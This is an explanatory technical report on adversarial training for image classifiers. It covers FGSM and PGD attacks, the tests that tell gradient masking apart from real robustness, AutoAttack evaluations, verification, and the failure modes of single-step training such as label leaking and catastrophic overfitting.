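# What adversarial training changes inside a neural network: features, decision boundaries or hidden gradients

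## What adversarial training is and what the dispute is about

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. At each training step, a search procedure slightly alters the training inputs to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network then trains on the altered inputs with their original labels. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. The method dates from 2013, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) still ranks it as the most effective defence of its kind.

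The gains from adversarial training are large and easy to measure, but researchers disagree about which change inside the network produces them. This is partly because they also disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that nearly a decade of work has produced no consensus on the cause.

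### Classifiers, input gradients and budgets

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one of several labels. A neural network does this in layers, so the whole network is a chain of functions:

$$\phi(x) = \phi_K(\phi_{K-1}(\dots \phi_1(x; W_1)\dots); W_K)$$

Each $\phi_k$ combines the previous layer's outputs using its weights $W_k$ and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A layer's outputs are its activations, and the vector of them is that layer's representation of the input. The last layer, which is normally linear, turns the final representation into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

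The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Ordinary training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The same method can compute the derivative with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed, which gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. Each entry in this gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases.

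In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used this information to search for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to $x + r$. They found a nearly indistinguishable, misclassified copy of every image they tried. The damage depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. For one small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel, almost twice as large, caused no errors.

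An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed budget, so that the model gets it wrong even though the true label is the same. The budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the perturbation $\delta$, which researchers usually measure in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. An L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 lets an attacker shift every number by 8 levels, which comes to an L2 length of about 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change just three numbers from 0 to 1, which the L∞ budget rules out.

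### The attacks and the training loop

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a simple linear model can have adversarial examples. If an attacker moves each of an image's $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, a linear score $w \cdot x$ rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change per pixel stays at $\varepsilon$ while the change in the score grows with $n$, so many invisible changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the score.

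To carry this over to a deep network, they replaced the loss by its straight-line approximation around $x$:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Within an L∞ budget, the $\delta$ that maximises the right-hand side pushes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

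$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM made adversarial training practical because it needs only one gradient computation, whereas the 2013 search was too slow to run throughout training on any scale. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. After training on a loss that weighted clean and FGSM inputs equally, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with random noise of up to the same size per pixel, and the error on FGSM examples stayed between 86% and 91%.

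FGSM relies on the loss being close to a straight line across the whole budget, and often it isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point inside the budget. For L∞, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For L2, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and $\Pi$ shrinks the total perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it exceeds that.

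Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put PGD inside the training loop and stated the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8$ brightness levels, one iteration goes like this:

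1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. With the weights fixed, compute the input gradient, shift every pixel value by 2 levels according to its sign, and clip back into the budget. Do this seven times.
4. Run the network on the resulting images, compute the loss against the original labels, and update the weights to lower it.
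5. Throw the perturbed images away. When the same photographs come round again, the attack starts afresh against the new weights.

Each weight update therefore takes about eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. The version above is called multi-step adversarial training, while single-step adversarial training uses perturbations from a single gradient step, usually FGSM.

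The weight update in step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, but the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that the update makes progress on the min-max problem. Under Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, the gradient of a smooth function taken at an exact inner maximum gives a direction of descent for the whole objective. Its conditions don't hold here, because networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

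They also checked whether PGD comes close to the true maximum by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places but at almost the same loss, with no extreme outliers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives this agreement as the reason for treating PGD as a good approximation to the worst case. The agreement is good evidence about attacks that follow gradients, but, as Mądry and colleagues conceded, it cannot rule out isolated maxima that gradients don't lead to.

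### Accuracy, boundaries and margins

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack and budget. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM but only 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack.

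The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, and an input's margin is its distance from that boundary. The 2013 search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification was in effect an attempt to measure margins. A network is truly robust at $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and the margin exceeds $\varepsilon$, because then no adversarial example exists within the budget.

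There is a useful approximation for the L2 case. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of its nearest rival. Then the margin is roughly

$$\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_2}$$

so a network can enlarge it either by widening the gap between the scores or by making that gap change more slowly as the input moves. (Some authors use "margin" for the gap $g$ itself, among them Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network can double that quantity by doubling all its scores, without moving the boundary at all.)

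### Two meanings of "feature"

Much of the argument about mechanism uses the word "feature", and the literature uses it for two different things.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a real number. Examples include how furry an image looks and the strength of a faint pixel pattern that no human notices. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robust if that correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust if it doesn't. This report calls such a function an input feature. The definition doesn't refer to a network, and the feature is present in the data whether or not any network detects it.

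Work on interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute, starts from the inside. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered the "any function of the input" definition and set it aside, because it makes an arbitrary mixture like "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". They had in mind properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. In a real network each such property corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, so that the representation is approximately a weighted sum:

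$$h(x) \approx \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

with $v_i$ the direction for feature $i$ and $a_i(x)$ the strength with which it is present. This is an activation feature. A layer can hold more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and then the directions overlap and reading off one picks up a little of the others.

The two meanings of "feature" overlap at the layer just before the output. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations there as the features a trained network uses, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) defines a feature as one unit of that layer. But the claim that adversarial training removes features could mean either that the output no longer depends on some pattern in the images or that a layer stores fewer directions. The first could happen without the second if the layer still stored the direction but the last layer gave it zero weight. Elimadi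 (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that the first causes the second, because a network that stops using non-robust features has fewer features to store and so packs them less tightly. This hypothesis needs evidence because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

### The question, and three answers to it

Moving an image a short way in a direction chosen using the input gradient drastically changes an ordinary network's output. After adversarial training, the output changes much less, and the dispute is about why.

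Adversarial training may change only the gradient. Under gradient masking, the input gradient is useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist within the budget. This remains a concern because it has happened often. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking. If masking is the explanation, a better search should find the adversarial examples that weaker attacks missed. Examples built on a different network, whose gradients still work, should also do more damage than examples built on the defended network. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong sign of masking when outside attacks succeed and direct ones fail. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) cites the opposite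 result, in which direct attacks do more damage, as evidence that its own defence is genuine.

Early results are mixed on whether adversarial training hides gradients. The FGSM-trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 17.9% of examples built against it and 19.6% of those built against the undefended network. Transferred attacks were therefore slightly more successful than direct ones, which may be a sign of hidden gradients. Direct attacks were much more successful than transferred ones against the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was 50.0% against direct seven-step attacks and 64.2% against attacks built on an independently trained copy.

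A different answer is that the loss really is flatter near the data. To second order,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature. If slope and curvature are both small throughout the budget, no perturbation achieves much, however the attacker chose it. "Throughout" is doing the work in that sentence. A masked network can also have a tiny gradient at the image itself and a cliff a short distance away, so measuring the slope at the data point cannot tell these two answers apart.

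If adversarial training works by flattening the loss, attacks that don't use gradients should also fail, and flattening the loss by other means should give similar protection. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) supports the second prediction. It reports that adversarial training lowered the curvature significantly, and that penalizing curvature alone made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. If the loss were perfectly linear within the budget, FGSM's single step would already be the best attack. The ten-point difference between FGSM and twenty-step PGD on CIFAR-10 means that some curvature remains.

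The remaining answer is that the network now uses different features and draws different boundaries. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different representations from standard ones. If so, clean accuracy should fall, because some of the abandoned patterns were useful, and the boundary should lie further from the data in the directions that attacks used to exploit. The representations should also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports such differences across 45 networks, three training objectives and five budgets, with the largest change in the most accurate defence.

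People who favour this answer disagree about what the change is. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that overlapping activation features are the primary cause of adversarial examples, while Stevinson and colleagues claim only that overlap is sufficient, not necessary, for vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples involve no non-robust input features and are blind spots of one particular set of weights.

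Adversarial training can flatten a network's loss and change its features at the same time. In a linear classifier with two classes, the two effects are hard to separate even in principle. The worst L∞ perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. To resist it, training has to shrink that sum relative to the score, and the most efficient way is to cut the weights on the many pixels that each contribute a little. The classifier then uses fewer pixels, and its loss is flatter as a result. A deep network, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, can become nearly constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, which a linear model cannot do. It could therefore flatten its loss while relying on much the same patterns as before.

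## How to tell hidden gradients from real robustness

High robust accuracy can mean that few adversarial examples exist or that the attack failed to find them. Gradient masking is the first explanation to check, because a flatter loss or new features need explaining only if the robustness is real.

### How gradients become useless

Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the nearest-neighbour classifier as an example of gradient masking. This classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output stays constant until a training image with a different label becomes the closest, and then it jumps, so the derivative is zero wherever it exists. The classifier still has adversarial examples, and an attacker can find them by building a smoothed version, following its gradients, and using the resulting images against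 the original.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described three ways the design of a defence can hide a neural network's gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some step in the network isn't smooth. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually has no effect and occasionally flips a digit. To get round this, Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards with the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp, a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels allowed per pixel, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the attack that the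 defence's designers had used.

Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the network makes at test time. One defence switches off neurons at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The remedy is to average. For a random transformation $t$ of the input,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

so the mean of several sampled gradients estimates the gradient of the average output. Ten samples per step were enough to bring that defence to 0%.

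Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The derivative of a chain of functions is a product of derivatives, and a long product can easily shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. A defence called PixelDefend has this problem because it uses a generative model to adjust the image many times before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and considered it impractical to attack by differentiating through the whole chain. Athalye and colleagues replaced the derivative of the chain with a simple approximation and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

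Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, seven of which relied on masking gradients. They broke six of those seven completely, and their attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of the time. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. One was the multi-step method of Mądry and colleagues, which had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this method does not mask gradients.

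That verdict does not apply to every defense that uses adversarial training. The thermometer encoding paper also combined its encoding with multi-step adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The attack used in training had been too weak to find the worst perturbations, so the network never learned to resist them.

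### Attacks through a substitute

Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need the target's gradients. Their attacker can only submit inputs and read the predicted labels. The attacker starts with a small set of images (100 in some experiments), gets the target's labels for them, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's derivatives to choose new inputs to submit, and repeats the cycle a few times. Finally, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target.

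Papernot and colleagues tried this on networks trained with FGSM examples. When the training budget was 0.15 and the attack budget 0.3, direct FGSM fooled the network on 10.12% of inputs and the substitute attack on 38.54%. When both budgets were 0.3, the rates were only 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against very small perturbations only masks gradients, while training against larger ones gives real protection. They didn't have enough evidence for the second claim, because both attacks took a single gradient step, and a network trained on single-step examples can learn to resist single-step attacks specifically.

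### Five signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masking. Each should be impossible, or very unlikely, when an attack is working properly.

One sign of hidden gradients is that a single-step attack does more damage than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack has the same information and can correct its course along the way, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

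Black-box attacks, which have no access to the target's weights or gradients, should also never beat white-box attacks, which have both, because a white-box attacker could always run the black-box attack instead. A black-box attack that does better is a warning sign of hidden gradients. The thermometer encoding paper reported that its adversarially trained network was 80% accurate against white-box attacks but 67% accurate against black-box examples transferred from another network.

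If an attack can change images by any amount, accuracy has to fall to zero. The attacker can turn every image the same grey, or replace a dog with a cat and count the answer "cat" as an error. If the model still classifies some images correctly, the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to the size of the allowed change, and its results for small changes are suspect too.

Random search shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack such as PGD misses. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and few directions in that space are harmful. If 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget include an adversarial example that PGD missed, the gradient was worse than no guidance. Finding none is only weak evidence of robustness, since random noise rarely fools undefended networks either.

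The last sign of hidden gradients is that a larger budget does not help the attacker. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, plus many more, so more images can be pushed across a decision boundary. Robust accuracy should therefore drop substantially as the budget grows. A plateau suggests that the search is missing the adversarial examples that the larger budget adds.

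### The signs applied to two defences

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, ran all five checks on a variant of adversarial training. Their defence adds a second network that uses the image to correct the classifier's label probabilities. Both networks train together on PGD examples. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels.

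Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran similar checks on many CIFAR-10 networks, including one trained by adversarial interpolation, another variant of adversarial training. The table compares the two by accuracy. AutoAttack, in the last row, is a stronger combination of attacks.

| Attack | Variant by Zhou and colleagues | Adversarial interpolation, tested by Gomes |
|---|---|---|
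| None | 82.72% | 91.5% |
| One gradient step | 76.81% | 76.0% |
| Many gradient steps | 44.83% | 73.5% |
| Black-box | 70.13% | 73.0% |
| Many steps, budget doubled | 26.59% | 70.0% |
| Many steps, unlimited budget | 0% | 4.0% |
| AutoAttack | 39.43% | 39.0% |

The network of Zhou and colleagues shows none of the signs of hidden gradients. Direct attacks reduce its accuracy far more than transferred ones, and accuracy falls from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% with each doubling of the budget. None of 100,000 random points around the images that PGD had failed to break was an adversarial example.

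By contrast, doubling the perturbation budget lowers the accuracy of a network trained with adversarial interpolation by only 3.5 points. The network still classifies 4% of images correctly when the perturbation has no size limit. The black-box attack, which estimates slopes from changes in the network's scores, is very slightly more effective than PGD. AutoAttack removes almost half of the apparent robustness.

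Yet both networks end up at about 39%. Adversarial interpolation had produced real robustness, but masking had inflated the measurement by more than 30 points. The signs can show that a measured robust accuracy is too high, but the true figure may still be above zero.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of one-step and many-step attacks is also less informative than it looks. They give only one PGD step size, 0.007, which is less than 2 of the 8 permitted brightness levels. If the one-step attack also used this size, it could change each pixel by less than a quarter of the permitted amount, and forty steps were almost bound to do better. Gomes treats a very large advantage for many steps as a warning, because it means that the gradient at the image points the wrong way, so a 32-point gap would have been worrying if the single step had been full-sized.

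The checks also don't show that the added network helps, since ordinary adversarial training alone does almost as well against AutoAttack. The variant scored 2.45 points higher than ordinary adversarial training against PGD, but only 0.42 points higher against AutoAttack (39.43% compared with 39.01%), which is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure.

### Measuring the degree of masking

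Results like these are why Gomes argues against treating masking as something a network either has or lacks. He tried several cheap measurements of its extent, and two worked best. One compares the FGSM perturbation for an image with the PGD perturbation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\cos\left(\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\, \delta_{\text{PGD}}\right)\right]$$

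The other measure, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at consecutive PGD iterations. Both measures are high if the first gradient is a good guide across the whole perturbation budget.

A ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained with PGD at 8 brightness levels scored 0.72 on the first measure and 0.59 on the second. Adversarial interpolation scored 0.45 and 0.30. A network trained with FGSM at 16 levels, which had zero accuracy against PGD, scored 0.07 and 0.08. Its gradients were also about 36 times longer than those of the PGD-trained network, so masking doesn't always make gradients tiny. In the masked networks that Gomes plotted, the loss rose sharply right next to the image and then fell again, which can make an attack that takes a single large step fail.

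A low score alone cannot identify masking. An undefended ResNet-18 scored even lower, at 0.06 and 0.04, yet PGD easily breaks undefended networks. The two measures capture how much the gradient turns within the budget, and they can help rank defended networks. Gomes also concedes that scores vary with architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust network for comparison.

### Attacks that use no gradients

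A more direct test is to attack without gradients. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. A typical one starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. Score-based attacks also use the class scores. Square Attack, one of the most efficient, changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

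Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks to make AutoAttack. It needs no tuning, and it counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. One of the gradient-based attacks, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The other two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, halve the step size when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far.

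Those two versions differ in the loss they maximise, and the reason is a form of masking that can happen by accident. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. Its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, $p_i$ the probability the network derives from it, and $y$ the correct class. Multiplying every score by a large constant changes no prediction. But it pushes $p_y$ towards 1 and the other probabilities towards 0 on correctly classified images, so every term shrinks, and at some point the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss in which any such constant cancels:

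$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. On one CIFAR-10 network whose gradients had almost all rounded to zero, the attack left 79.67% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 41.16% when it used the new loss.

AutoAttack lets researchers compare gradient attacks with random search on the same network. The table below shows this comparison for two networks from Mądry and colleagues and one built with k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes that defence as intentionally masking gradients. Small changes to the input alter which activations are kept, which makes the output jump.

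| Network tested by Croce and Hein | Clean accuracy | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| K-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For the PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, gradient attacks lower accuracy by almost nine points more than random search does, as expected if gradients are not hidden. Adding the other attacks lowers it by only another quarter of a point. On MNIST, random search beats gradient attacks by two points, so on a strict reading of the black-box sign, even multi-step adversarial training masks gradients a little on that data set. But accuracy remains at 88.5% under all the attacks, which masking cannot explain on this evidence. The k-winners-take-all network loses a further 12 points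 to random search, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy far below the 52.4% its designers reported.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Adversarial interpolation fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. Croce and Hein found that the most robust defences were all variations on adversarial training or ways of fine-tuning it. The best on CIFAR-10, which used additional training data, kept 59.53% robust accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels.

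AutoAttack has since become the standard measurement on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 networks, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each network's AutoAttack result next to the best known estimate of its robustness, because other attacks sometimes find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

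### Proof instead of attack

Attacks of either kind give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while verification gives a lower limit.

For a small network, robustness can be checked exactly. Most image networks use units that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs. For any fixed set of units at zero, the whole network is linear, and finding the worst perturbation is a standard optimisation problem. A solver searches through the possible patterns of active units, ruling out large groups at once, until it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the budget. Gradient masking doesn't affect the result, because the solver doesn't rely on the input gradient. However, the number of patterns can double with each additional unit, which makes exact answers impractical for large networks. Faster methods give only a guaranteed lower limit on robustness.

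Croce and Hein report one case where the verified lower limit on robust accuracy nearly meets the upper limit found by attacks. An MNIST network had a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. No future attack within that budget can lower the network's accuracy by more than another 0.64 points. Its designers had trained it to make such guarantees possible, so this isn't a proof about PGD training, but it shows that real robustness of this size can exist and that a good set of attacks can measure it closely. For large perturbations on CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with what adversarial training achieves against attacks.

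### What a pass proves

A network can pass every check short of verification and still be vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues make a strong case for this. They used well-known tools to break thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of these defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. No single attack would have been enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

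Their analysis also suggests how a misleading evaluation could show none of the five signs. In many of the evaluations, the attack maximised a loss that was a poor stand-in for misclassification, so even a perfect search for its maximum could have missed adversarial examples. More steps and bigger budgets may still lower accuracy under such a loss, as they would in a sound test, but a better loss would lower it further at every budget. The absence of the signs is therefore necessary for a trustworthy result but not sufficient. Croce and Hein likewise offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack.

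The better argument that multi-step adversarial training gives real robustness is its record against attacks. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. In 2020, it kept 44.04% under AutoAttack, which added new losses and a random search. Defences that relied on masking typically lost tens of points once someone designed an attack for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks. This argument rests on failed attacks, so a stronger attack could in principle overturn it, but it has held up for most of a decade.

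The robustness is real, but only for the kind and size of perturbation tested. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on L∞ perturbations gives limited protection under other measures of distance, and the 2026 paper lists the same limitation. The tests also don't show how the network resists. Attacks and verifiers check only whether the label changes within the perturbation budget, so a network can pass whether or not its features have changed.

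## When adversarial training itself hides gradients

Multi-step adversarial training has a good record because PGD comes close to solving the inner maximisation. With a weaker training attack, a network can reach a low training loss without becoming robust.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, met this problem when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely. When each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels, the adversarially trained network classified 74.5% of the single-step images correctly, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. When they ran the same attack in many small steps, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 3.0%, barely above the ordinary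 network's 1.8%.

### How a network can mislead a single gradient step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the failure by pointing out that single-step training changes the objective. It replaces the worst perturbation with whatever the single step produces:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\right]$$

A flexible network can make this small by being robust, so that no point in the budget has a high loss. It can also reach a degenerate minimum, where

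$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In that case harmful perturbations exist, but the single step doesn't find them.

Very little bending of the loss is enough, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose that the loss depends on the change $\delta$ to one pixel as

$$L(\delta) = a\delta - c\sin(k\delta)$$

with $a$, $c$ and $k$ positive. Over any appreciable distance the first term dominates, so the attacker should increase the pixel. But the slope at $\delta = 0$ is $a - ck$, which is negative whenever $ck > a$. The height of the ripple, $c$, can be tiny if $k$ is large. FGSM then moves the pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the wrong direction and lowers the loss by about $a\varepsilon$.

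Tramèr and colleagues looked for such bending in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network of the same design, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network had a longer input gradient (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the loss had not become flat near the images.

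They then designed an attack to get past the ripples by taking a small random step away from the image before following the gradient. With changes limited to 16 levels, this attack raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random one raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the image.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested single-step attack images on a different, undefended network. Images built on the adversarially trained network fooled it 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images built on the ordinary version. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, as well as teaching the network to resist the attack's images.

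Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations. In the better of two ImageNet runs with the same architecture, the single-step attack's loss rose from 7% to 18% of the iterative attack's, and the highest error under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. With the gradient less masked, the single-step attack gave a more accurate measure of the network's vulnerability, but direct iterative attacks still succeeded about as often as before.

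### Label leaking

Another weakness of FGSM as a training attack is that it computes the perturbation from the true label. The perturbation can therefore contain information about that label, which the network can learn to use. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They say an example leaks its label if the network classifies it correctly when the attack used the true label but misclassifies it when the attack did not.

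The effect can be large. A network they trained with FGSM was more accurate on FGSM images with a budget of 8 levels (88.7%) than on clean ImageNet images (76.6%). A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the true label, scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on perturbed ones. The advantage also disappeared under iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

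Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with FGSM in 2014, though on only 79 of 10,000 test images. They recommended using the network's predicted label instead of the true one when computing the perturbation.

Label leaking and misleading gradients are separate faults. Their main ImageNet network was never trained on perturbations computed from the true label, yet its accuracy still fell to 3.0% under the iterative attack, so removing the leak does not remove the degenerate minimum.

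### Catastrophic overfitting

Results like these gave single-step training a poor reputation until *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that it could work if each FGSM step started from a random point in the budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, this gave 44.01% robust accuracy against 50-step PGD, and a slightly larger step raised it to 46.06%. Seven-step PGD training under a similarly fast schedule reached 50.69% but took more than five times as long. The same FGSM training without the random start gave 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

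Single-step training can thus produce real robustness, as Wong and colleagues confirmed on MNIST by exact verification. At a budget of 0.1, a small FGSM-trained network was provably robust on 96.8% of test images, and a PGD-trained one on 96.7%.

In each failed run, the network became moderately robust, and then its accuracy against PGD dropped to zero within one or two passes through the training data (epochs). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training before the collapse gave 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

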